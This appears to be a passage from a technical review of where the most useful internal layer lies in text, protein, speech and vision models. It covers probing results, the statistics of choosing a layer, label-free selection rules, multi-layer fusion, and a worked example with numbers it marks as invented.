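Cheng and colleagues then trained small nonlinear probes to detect swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. They also trained linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments. Accuracy on nearly all of these tasks levelled off within the high-dimensional phase. Sentence length became harder to decode in the same layers. Information about which words a passage contained also declined there but recovered somewhat in later layers, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a word.

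Models whose peak began earlier also predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. The 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so they are weaker evidence than points from 15 separate models would be.

#### Why the two accounts differ

Valeriani and colleagues found the best layers after the peak in dimension, where dimension is low, and saw accuracy fall steeply near the output. Cheng and colleagues found that features were already good within the peak and that accuracy fell little afterwards. On their account, accuracy becomes good enough at some layer and stays that way, so no layer is clearly the best.

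Differences between the probes could explain much of this. The constructed datasets showed that unrelated variation hurts neighbour-based measures more than linear probes. Features could therefore become linearly usable during expansion but bring inputs of the same class close together only after the unrelated variation has shrunk. This would also explain why the loss near the output is large for neighbours and small for linear classifiers.

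Studies also differ in how they pool tokens. Valeriani and colleagues averaged all of them, whereas a probe on the last token can only use what attention has copied there. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, describe an example in small models that alternate full attention with more efficient variants. When a linear probe on the last token had to identify an item placed somewhere in a long text, its accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

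The two studies may disagree less about the depth of the best layer than about its geometry. In a preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Valeriani and colleagues found the highest overlap with sentiment at 30% of the depth, where dimension had its first minimum. In four of Cheng and colleagues' five models, the high-dimensional phase runs from about 20% to 60% of the depth, which includes that point. Running both probes with both kinds of pooling on one model would show how much the probe and the pooling each matter.

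### Protein models

Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, ran a linear and a k-NN probe at every layer for 13 protein models and 15 tasks. The best layers for the two probes were a median of two layers apart. At least for proteins, changing the probe usually moves the best layer only a little.

The last layer was best in 39 of 186 combinations of model and task with the linear probe and in 30 with k-NN. These counts don't mean much by themselves, because if all 33 layers of a model were equally good, the last would be best only 3% of the time. How performance changed with depth is more informative. On tasks about whole proteins, such as predicting melting temperature or location in the cell, performance rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% of the depth, and then declined. Choosing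 a better layer improved results by up to 37%.

When the probe instead had to predict a property of a single residue, such as whether it belonged to a helix or bound a small molecule, performance kept rising through almost all layers of most models. Joeres and colleagues attribute this to the training task, which is also about single residues. Linear probes for the hidden or next amino acid also improved almost steadily with depth.

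Pooling is another possible reason, because the residue probes use one token's vector while the whole-protein probes use a vector pooled over the entire chain. The late layers may describe each residue well, but in a form that is lost when the vectors are pooled. This could be tested by predicting a whole-protein label computed from residue labels, such as the share of residues in a helix. If accuracy on that label also kept rising in the late layers, pooling would not be the problem.

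Joeres and colleagues also fine-tuned a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 on six whole-protein tasks. The curves then rose almost steadily to the last layer, and probes for hidden amino acids got worse. A late peak was expected, as with the fine-tuned vision transformer described earlier, but the result confirms that the architecture does not force the late layers to decline. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* that fine-tuning left the early layers of nearly all models mostly unchanged and altered the later ones more.

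The choice of labels made little difference to the shape of the curve across layers. Two sets of labels from the same dataset, ten cell locations and membrane proteins against all others, gave curves with a correlation of 0.98. Tasks that involve protein structure may be a partial exception to the mid-depth peak. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) cites an earlier finding that ESM-2's performance levels off in the middle layers on tasks that don't involve structure.

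### Speech models

Speech models turn a recording into one vector, or frame, for every 20 milliseconds. Convolutional layers compute local sound features, and 12 or 24 transformer layers add context. The two most studied models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, are both trained with stretches of the recording hidden, but their training targets differ. wav2vec 2.0 is trained to distinguish the correct local sound features of a hidden frame from wrong ones, while HuBERT is trained to predict which cluster a hidden frame belongs to. The first version of HuBERT uses clusters of simple sound measurements, and the second is trained from random weights using clusters of the first version's layer-6 activations.

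Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, found that the early layers of wav2vec 2.0 resemble the sound spectrum, and that later layers represent phones (the individual speech sounds), followed by word identity and word meaning. The order then reverses, and the activations become more like the local sound features again. In the 12-layer model, information about phones was highest at layers 6 and 7. In a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, information about word identity was highest from layer 12 to 18, and information about word meaning from 14 to 16.

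*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) compared eleven models using canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of activations that correlate best with the labels. Like a linear probe, it detects only linear relationships. In models trained to recover local sound features, the correlation with phone and word labels peaked in the middle layers. In HuBERT and its successor WavLM, which was trained on noisy and overlapping speech, it was strongest in higher layers.

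For speech recognition and for identifying a speaker's request, the best single layer was always below the top two, and it often matched or beat a learned weighted sum of all layers. A layer's correlation with words was a better guide to its task performance than its learned weight, with average rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.66 respectively.

#### What moves the peak

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in both their loss and their targets. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two by training HuBERT with each kind of loss on each set of targets. The loss made no comparable difference. Moving from the first targets to the second shifted the peak for word identity from layers 6 and 7 to layer 9 and raised the correlation there from about 0.60 to 0.66. A wav2vec 2.0 model with twice as many training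 steps still behaved like the first-stage models, so longer training was not the cause.

The second set of targets also had 500 clusters instead of 100, which could have contributed. But a third round, again with 500 clusters, raised the word correlation further, so the number of clusters can't be the whole explanation. These results are some of the best evidence for any modality that the training target determines where a peak falls, because the architecture, recordings and number of steps stayed the same.

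*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the shift with trained probes. HuBERT's best layer for phonemes was layer 5 after 250,000 steps on the first targets and layer 9 after the same number of steps on the second. A linear probe and a small nonlinear one gave the same best layers. wav2vec 2.0 did best at layers 7 and 8. Its phoneme score fell from 0.83 at layer 8 to 0.69 at the last layer, while HuBERT's was only about 0.03 lower at its last layer than at its best.

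#### Voices and words

Pitch in absolute terms, which depends strongly on the speaker, was easiest to read at layer 1 in both models at every point in training. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) found that most other voice characteristics also correlated best with early layers (1 to 10) of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM.

The best layer for speaker identity is less consistent. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), wav2vec 2.0 probes for speaker identity peaked in early layers and sometimes in the final one. Huo and Dunbar's first-stage models had their highest speaker correlation in the final layers, but the correlation in those layers dropped after the second stage. Huo and Dunbar averaged over whole recordings, which should favour anything that stays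 constant throughout a recording, such as the voice.

A probe can often guess a word from its sounds, so a high word score doesn't necessarily mean that a layer represents whole words. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) removed the part of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 activations that phoneme labels could predict, then trained a linear word probe on what remained. Removing what pairs of neighbouring phonemes could predict lowered word accuracy slightly more in the earlier layers, which suggests that word scores there rely more on the sequence of sounds. Phoneme probes still scored above chance afterwards, so the removal was incomplete.

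### Comparing the modalities

The table gives each peak as a percentage of the network's depth. Overlap means the share of nearest neighbours with the same label.

| Model | Training task | Probe and label | Pooling | Peak depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Mamba, BERT | Next token or masked words | Mostly distances, 32 text tasks | One vector per text | Often near 50% | Skean and colleagues |
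| Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Next token | Linear, text classification | Mean | 50–70% | Odonnat and colleagues |
| Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia | Next token | Linear, sentiment and toxicity | Last token | Levels off between 20% and 60% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Next token | Overlap, sentiment | Mean | 30% | Valeriani and colleagues |
| Image GPT | Next pixel | Overlap, object class | Mean | 40% | Valeriani and colleagues |
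| ESM-2 | Masked amino acids | Overlap, remote homologs | Mean | Plateau from about 40% until the last layers | Valeriani and colleagues |
| 13 protein models | Masked or next amino acids | Linear and k-NN, whole-protein labels | One vector per protein | 10–90% | Joeres and colleagues |
| 10 of the same models | Masked or next amino acids | Linear and k-NN, residue labels | None | Near 100% | Joeres and colleagues |
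| wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers | Pick out the correct sound features | Clustering, phones | Mean of each phone's middle third | 50–58% | Pasad and colleagues (2021) |
| HuBERT, first targets | Predict clusters of sound measurements | Linear correlation, words | Mean over each word | 50–58% | Huo and Dunbar |
| HuBERT, second targets | Predict clusters of layer-6 activations | Linear correlation, words | Mean over each word | 75% | Huo and Dunbar |

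Most adjacent rows differ in several columns, so readers can't use the table to rank text, speech and proteins by where their best layers fall. The two HuBERT rows give the cleanest comparison because they share the same label, measure and pooling. The two protein rows use the same networks but different labels and pooling. The depth of the best layer also varies at least as much within one modality as between modalities. Among next-token text models alone, the peak ranges from 30% to 70% of the depth, though the probes and pooling also differ.

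## Deciding whether a peak is real and which layer to use

Every depth curve has a highest point, even if all the layers are equally good. Before recommending a layer, an experimenter needs to know how much the scores would change on different test inputs, and how much of the best layer's lead comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

### The error on a single score

If a probe correctly classifies a share $p$ of $n$ independent test inputs, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy, this is 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 test images and 1.4 with 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with 1,000 images it runs from roughly 67% to 73%.

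The formula underestimates the standard error when test inputs come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Frames from one video or recordings of one person cause the same problem in a layer sweep.

### The best of many layers

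Suppose each of a network's 24 layers has a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors on 1,000 test images are independent. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points. The largest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about $1.95 \times 1.45 = 2.8$ points too high on average. The experimenter will report a gain of that size over the last layer when there is none. With 50,000 images the bias is 0.4 points.

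Independent errors are the worst case. All the layers are tested on the same images, and an unusually easy set of images raises every score without changing the ranking. Let $q$ be the share of images on which one layer is right and another is wrong, and assume it is the same for every pair of layers. Then

$$\text{bias} \approx 1.95\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}.$$

| Images on which exactly one of two layers is right | Bias with 1,000 images | Bias with 50,000 images |
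|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent errors) | 2.8 points | 0.40 points |
| 15% | 1.7 points | 0.24 points |
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.14 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Neighbouring layers of one network probably agree even more often, so the last row may be the most realistic. The bias also shrinks if one layer is clearly ahead, because the others then rarely score highest by chance.

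In practice the effect ranges from negligible to large. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and compared the highest score with the score of a layer chosen on separate data. The highest score was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) made the same comparison for networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in one of them. A layer chosen on test data can never score below the output, but the layer chosen on validation data did so in nine of the 36 comparisons.

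That 0.034 difference between the two scores includes both the upward bias from luck and a loss from switching to different people. Some of the benchmarks use different people for validation and testing, so a layer that suits one group may be a poor choice for the other.

### Testing a peak

The remedy is to choose the layer on validation inputs and score it once on test inputs not used to choose it. With few labels, cross-validation also works. *Character Information in Language Models* splits the data into three parts, picks the layer for each part by its average accuracy on the other two, and averages the three scores. A small validation set may still pick the wrong layer, but if two layers are nearly equal, picking the worse one lowers the score only slightly.

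The next step is to compare the chosen layer with the last one on the same test inputs. Let $b$ be the share that only the chosen layer gets right, and $c$ the share that only the last layer gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A paired test compares two layers on the same inputs, so inputs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. This is usually much more sensitive than comparing two separate error bars, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it as a general practice. Small differences still take a lot of data to detect. If one layer is right and the other wrong on 10% of inputs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point requires about 7,800 test inputs.

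The comparisons are best chosen in advance, because a 24-layer network has 276 pairs of layers, and about 14 would differ at the 5% level even if all the layers were equally good. A single overall test can be used to check whether the layers differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same result as a paired t-test for two models.

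Repeating the sweep with several random seeds is useful only if the seed changes something that can affect the result. A converged logistic regression gives the same result every time on the same data, so Jeon and colleagues report no spread for frozen probes on fixed splits. Drawing new training and validation sets shows how much the peak depends on which labelled examples are used. Supporting a claim about a training method, such as masked reconstruction, also requires training several networks from different random starts.

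A range of layers is often a more accurate result than a single layer. One can report every layer that scores within a point of the best on validation data, or resample the inputs a thousand times and count how often each layer scores highest. If the top layer varies between 7 and 10 across resamples, reporting only layer 9 implies more precision than the data support.

A peak can also be real even if training didn't produce it. On a task of telling imagined movements apart, Jeon and colleagues' own model scored 0.507 at its output, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An early stage scored 0.708, far more than chance could explain. But the same stage of an untrained copy did about as well, and a simple measure of signal strength in five frequency bands scored 0.741. Pretraining had apparently added little at the peak, and the later stages had made the signal harder to read.

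### Choosing a layer with labels

With labels, the obvious method is to score every layer on a validation set, which takes little compute once the activations are stored. Batra and colleagues used about 50 GPU-hours to train the probes for the 25 text models described earlier, or roughly 20 seconds per layer score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends scanning the layers of each model separately. In GPT-2 Small and BERT, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points of area under the ROC curve, and it was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. On an easier version of the task, nearly every layer scored perfectly, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

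When several layers tie for the highest cross-validated score, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest. Using an earlier layer saves computation because the layers after it don't need to run. Taking features from layer 8 of 12, for example, saves about a third.

### Choosing a layer without labels

When there are no labels yet, the only guide is the shape of the activations. Effective rank estimates how many directions they use. It is $\exp(S)$ from the entropy formula in the previous section, applied to the pooled activations of many inputs. The shares are instead computed from the singular values of the activation matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. The rule is to choose the layer with the highest effective rank, on the assumption that more directions give a probe more to work with. Effective rank doesn't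 measure whether those directions are related to the labels.

Batra and colleagues tested this rule, several others and their own Stable Geometry Index on 383 combinations of text encoder, dataset, pooling and probe. The gain is the average improvement over the last layer, in percentage points.

| How the layer is chosen | Gain | Choice is among the three best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 51.7% |
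| Effective rank | 0.45 | 42.8% |
| Always the last layer | 0.00 | 38.9% |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 39.7% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 34.7% |
| Best layer, found with labels | 3.00 | 100% |

Choosing a layer by its intrinsic dimension does worse than always taking the last layer. That isn't surprising, since the best layers of protein models had low intrinsic dimension while useful features in language models appeared in layers where it was high, so a rule that always favours low or always favours high dimension could not suit both.

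The index seems to recover 40% of the possible gain. The true share is probably higher, because the 3.00 includes the bias described above from picking the best layer on the same scores used to report it.

#### The four ingredients

The index is the sum $G = R + C + S + P$ at each layer, and the selected layer has the highest sum. Each measurement is first rescaled across the layers of one network, usually so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1.

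| Term | What it measures | Which layers score high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, residual | How well a power law fits the singular values | Those with a poor fit | 1 |
| $C$, capacity | Effective rank | Those that use many directions | 2 |
| $S$, stability | Ratio of largest to smallest singular value, counted twice, and intrinsic dimension | Those with a small ratio and high dimension | About 3 |
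| $P$, depth | Position in the network | Those near 80% of the depth | 1 |

The reason for the residual term is mostly empirical, and Batra and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Their formula rewards a poor fit, but in an appendix table they describe the term as rewarding a low error. The stability term has a clearer purpose. If the smallest singular values are tiny, a linear probe needs huge weights to use the corresponding directions, and those weights also amplify noise.

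The depth term depends only on a layer's position in the network, not on its activations. For layer $\ell$ of $L$, with $d = \ell/L$, it is $d^4(1-d)$ after rescaling. In a 12-layer network this gives 1.00 to layer 10, 0.98 to layer 9, 0.82 to layer 8, 0.39 to layer 6 and 0 to layer 12. The term therefore penalises the last layer most, and the last layer is the baseline that the index has to beat.

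Removing the depth term reduces the gain from 1.20 to 0.73 points and the share of choices in the top three from 51.7% to 44.9%. The term's built-in preference therefore accounts for about 40% of the gain, but the geometric terms alone still beat effective rank.

The evaluation lacks a comparison with a rule that uses only depth. The best layer in these encoders was at a median of 73% of the depth, so always taking layer 9 of 12 is a serious alternative. Two results suggest that this rule would do worse. Doubling the weight of the depth term lowers the gain to 0.38, and removing effective rank while keeping the depth term lowers it to zero. But neither result measures the simple rule directly, and until someone tests it, it is hard to say how much the geometry adds.

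Batra and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.54 for the overall gain. The 383 combinations come from only 12 models and 8 datasets, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The index has no fitted coefficients, but its squares and fourth powers are still choices, and they compared the variants they report using the same 383 combinations.

The gain was 6.51 points in encoder-decoder models, where the last layer is often very poor, but 0.11 in decoder-only models. The decoder-only tests used only multiple-choice questions, and no image models were tested. The index is a reasonable starting point for a text encoder without labels, but its choice is worth checking with even a few hundred labelled examples.

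### Combining layers instead of choosing one

Someone who only wants accuracy may not need to choose a single layer. The simplest way to combine layers is a weighted average, $\sum_\ell w_\ell h^{(\ell)}$, with weights learned together with the classifier. This adds one parameter per layer but gives every feature in a layer the same weight. On 191 of the encoder combinations, all using the CLS token, a learned average scored 0.683, below the last layer alone (0.692) and the best single layer (0.715).

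Another approach, used by the 2022 method Head2Toe, selects individual features. Head2Toe connects a linear classifier to the features of every layer and keeps the most useful ones. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues note in *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* that it outperformed probes on the last layer.

#### LOES

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, proposed Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), which uses labels to pick three or four whole layers. It works on a fifth of the training data:

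1. Fit a ridge regression from every layer to the labels. Pick the layer with the best combination of low error and evenly spread variance.
2. From each remaining layer, subtract everything that the chosen layers can predict linearly.
3. Fit what is left to the part of the labels that the chosen layers have not yet explained.
4. Add the layer with the best score. The score rewards low error, evenly spread variance and well-separated class averages, and penalises similarity to the layers already chosen.
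5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are enough layers, then join their features and train a linear classifier on them.

On seven image datasets, a frozen small DINOv2 averaged 73.5% with its last layer, 75.0% with a learned average of layers, 75.4% with the last three layers joined and 78.0% with three layers chosen by LOES. Most of LOES's advantage over the last three layers came from one dataset of car models, where it scored 60.1% against 50.1%.

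A control with randomly chosen layers suggests that using several layers often matters more than selecting them carefully. The table shows the accuracy of ModernBERT, a 22-layer text encoder, on two tasks that involve classifying users' requests.

| Layers used | Request scenario | Request domain | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 62.8 | 78.1 | None |
| Four at random | 77.5 | 93.9 | None |
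| Four with the best probes | 78.8 | 94.6 | 840 seconds |
| Four chosen by LOES | 78.5 | 94.5 | 5 seconds |

Four random layers get at least 93% of LOES's gain on both tasks. Taking the four layers with the best individual probes works just as well as LOES, so LOES's advantage over an ordinary sweep is speed. In a 12-layer BERT, where it was possible to try all 220 sets of three layers, LOES came within 1.2 points of the best set on one task and 1.7 points on another.

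This may also explain why intrinsic dimension looks better here than in the earlier comparison, since a poor rule for choosing one layer can still work well for choosing four. The four ModernBERT layers selected by intrinsic dimension averaged 61.2% over seven text datasets, compared with 54.3% for the last layer and 64.9% for LOES.

#### Attentive fusion

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2026), an earlier version of Ciernik and colleagues' paper, uses attention to combine all the layers of a vision transformer. The method takes two vectors from each layer, the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, or 24 vectors for a 12-layer model. A small attention module learns how much weight to give each vector, and the combined result goes to a linear classifier. The weights can change from image to image, unlike those of a learned average.

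The experiments covered nine models from the DINOv2, CLIP and supervised families, tested on 20 datasets. The table gives average gains over a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token.

| Features | Linear classifier | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token and patch average, last layer | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| CLS token and patch average, all layers | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| All tokens, last layer | Not tested | 5.3 |

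Fusing all the layers gains 5.5 points, but attention over all the tokens of the last layer gains nearly as much, so the last layer's patches still contain much of what the CLS token lacks. Attention over patches did better on car and aircraft models and on house numbers, which depend on small details. Fusion was more consistent and improved the average score on all 20 datasets.

Fusion's gains varied widely around the average, from 27 points on house numbers and 13 on traffic signs to less than one point on pet breeds and flowers. They also depended on the baseline. In a smaller comparison with attentive probes on single layers, fusion often beat the best layer, but by much less than it beat the last layer's CLS token.

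For a base-size model and 100 classes, the fusion probe has 4.8 million weights, compared with 1.8 million for a linear classifier on all the joined vectors and 77,000 for one on a single CLS token. The fusion probe overfitted on two datasets, one of which consists of tissue images where the relevant area is small. Like any method that uses the last layer, it requires running the whole network.

The baselines in this study cast some doubt on the size of LOES's gains. The nine last-layer probes, which included the small DINOv2, averaged 77.8% on the same dataset of car models, but the small DINOv2's last layer scored only about 49% in the LOES experiments. The LOES probes all trained for 15 passes at one low learning rate, so the baseline may not have converged. Joining three layers gives the classifier more features and speeds up its training, which could account for part of the improvement.

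### A worked sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. A 12-layer image model, trained without labels, supplies features for sorting photographs into ten classes. Of the 20,000 labelled photographs, 16,000 are for training the probes, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The experimenter averages the patch tokens of the residual stream at each layer, before the final normalisation, and tunes the penalty and the number of neighbours separately for each layer. Validation accuracies are in percent.

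| Layer | k-NN | k-NN, standardised | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 37.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 42.1 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| 6 | 61.3 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| 7 | **64.0** | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| 8 | 63.1 | **67.9** | 73.2 |
| 9 | 60.2 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 65.8 | **74.1** |
| 11 | 50.3 | 63.0 | 72.5 |
| 12 | 45.1 | 60.2 | 70.1 |

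The three curves peak at layers 7, 8 and 10. Standardising the features raises k-NN accuracy by 15 points at layer 12 but by only 1 point at layer 1, so most of the steep fall in the first column comes from a few features with very large values. The standardised curve is fairer to compare with the linear probe, which also used standardised features.

Before trusting the linear-probe curve, the experimenter checks that the training loss stopped falling at every layer and that no chosen penalty was at the end of its range. An untrained copy of the network never scores above 38% with the same probe, so the architecture alone does not explain the peak at layer 10.

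Each validation score has a standard error of about one point. Layers 8 to 10 score within a point of the best layer for the linear probe, as do layers 8 and 9 for k-NN. The experimenter then picks four comparisons and runs them once on the test photographs.

| Comparison | Only the layer named first is right | Only the other is right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 10 against 12 | 170 | 116 | 2.7 | 1.0 to 4.4 |
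| Linear, layer 10 against 8 | 102 | 90 | 0.6 | −0.8 to 2.0 |
| k-NN, layer 8 against 12 | 320 | 166 | 7.7 | 5.6 to 9.8 |
| k-NN, layer 8 against 10 | 190 | 146 | 2.2 | 0.4 to 4.0 |

The last layer is clearly worse with both probes. The two linear scores come from the same photographs, so the 2.7-point gain has a standard error of 0.8 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different photographs would have given a standard error of 1.4 points, and the gain would have looked inconclusive.

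Whether the two probes peak at different layers is less certain. The linear probe does about equally well at layers 8 and 10. The k-NN probe seems to do better at layer 8, but correcting for four comparisons widens the last interval enough to include zero. The experimenter therefore redraws the training and validation sets five times, without using the test photographs. The linear probe does best at layer 10 in three draws and at layer 9 in two, while k-NN does best at layer 8 in four draws and at layer 9 in one. This supports a small difference between the peaks but doesn't settle the question, because the five draws share many photographs.

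A defensible statement of the result is:

On these ten classes, with 1,600 training photographs per class and averaged patch features, a linear probe did best at layers 8 to 10 of this model. Layer 10, chosen on validation data, beat the last layer by 2.7 points on test data (95% interval 1.0 to 4.4). A k-NN probe on standardised features did best at layers 8 and 9, and layer 8 beat the last layer by 7.7 points (5.6 to 9.8). The two probes may peak a layer or two apart.

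In practice, layer 8 is a sensible choice with either probe. The linear probe scores perhaps half a point lower there than at its best layer, but the last four layers don't have to run.
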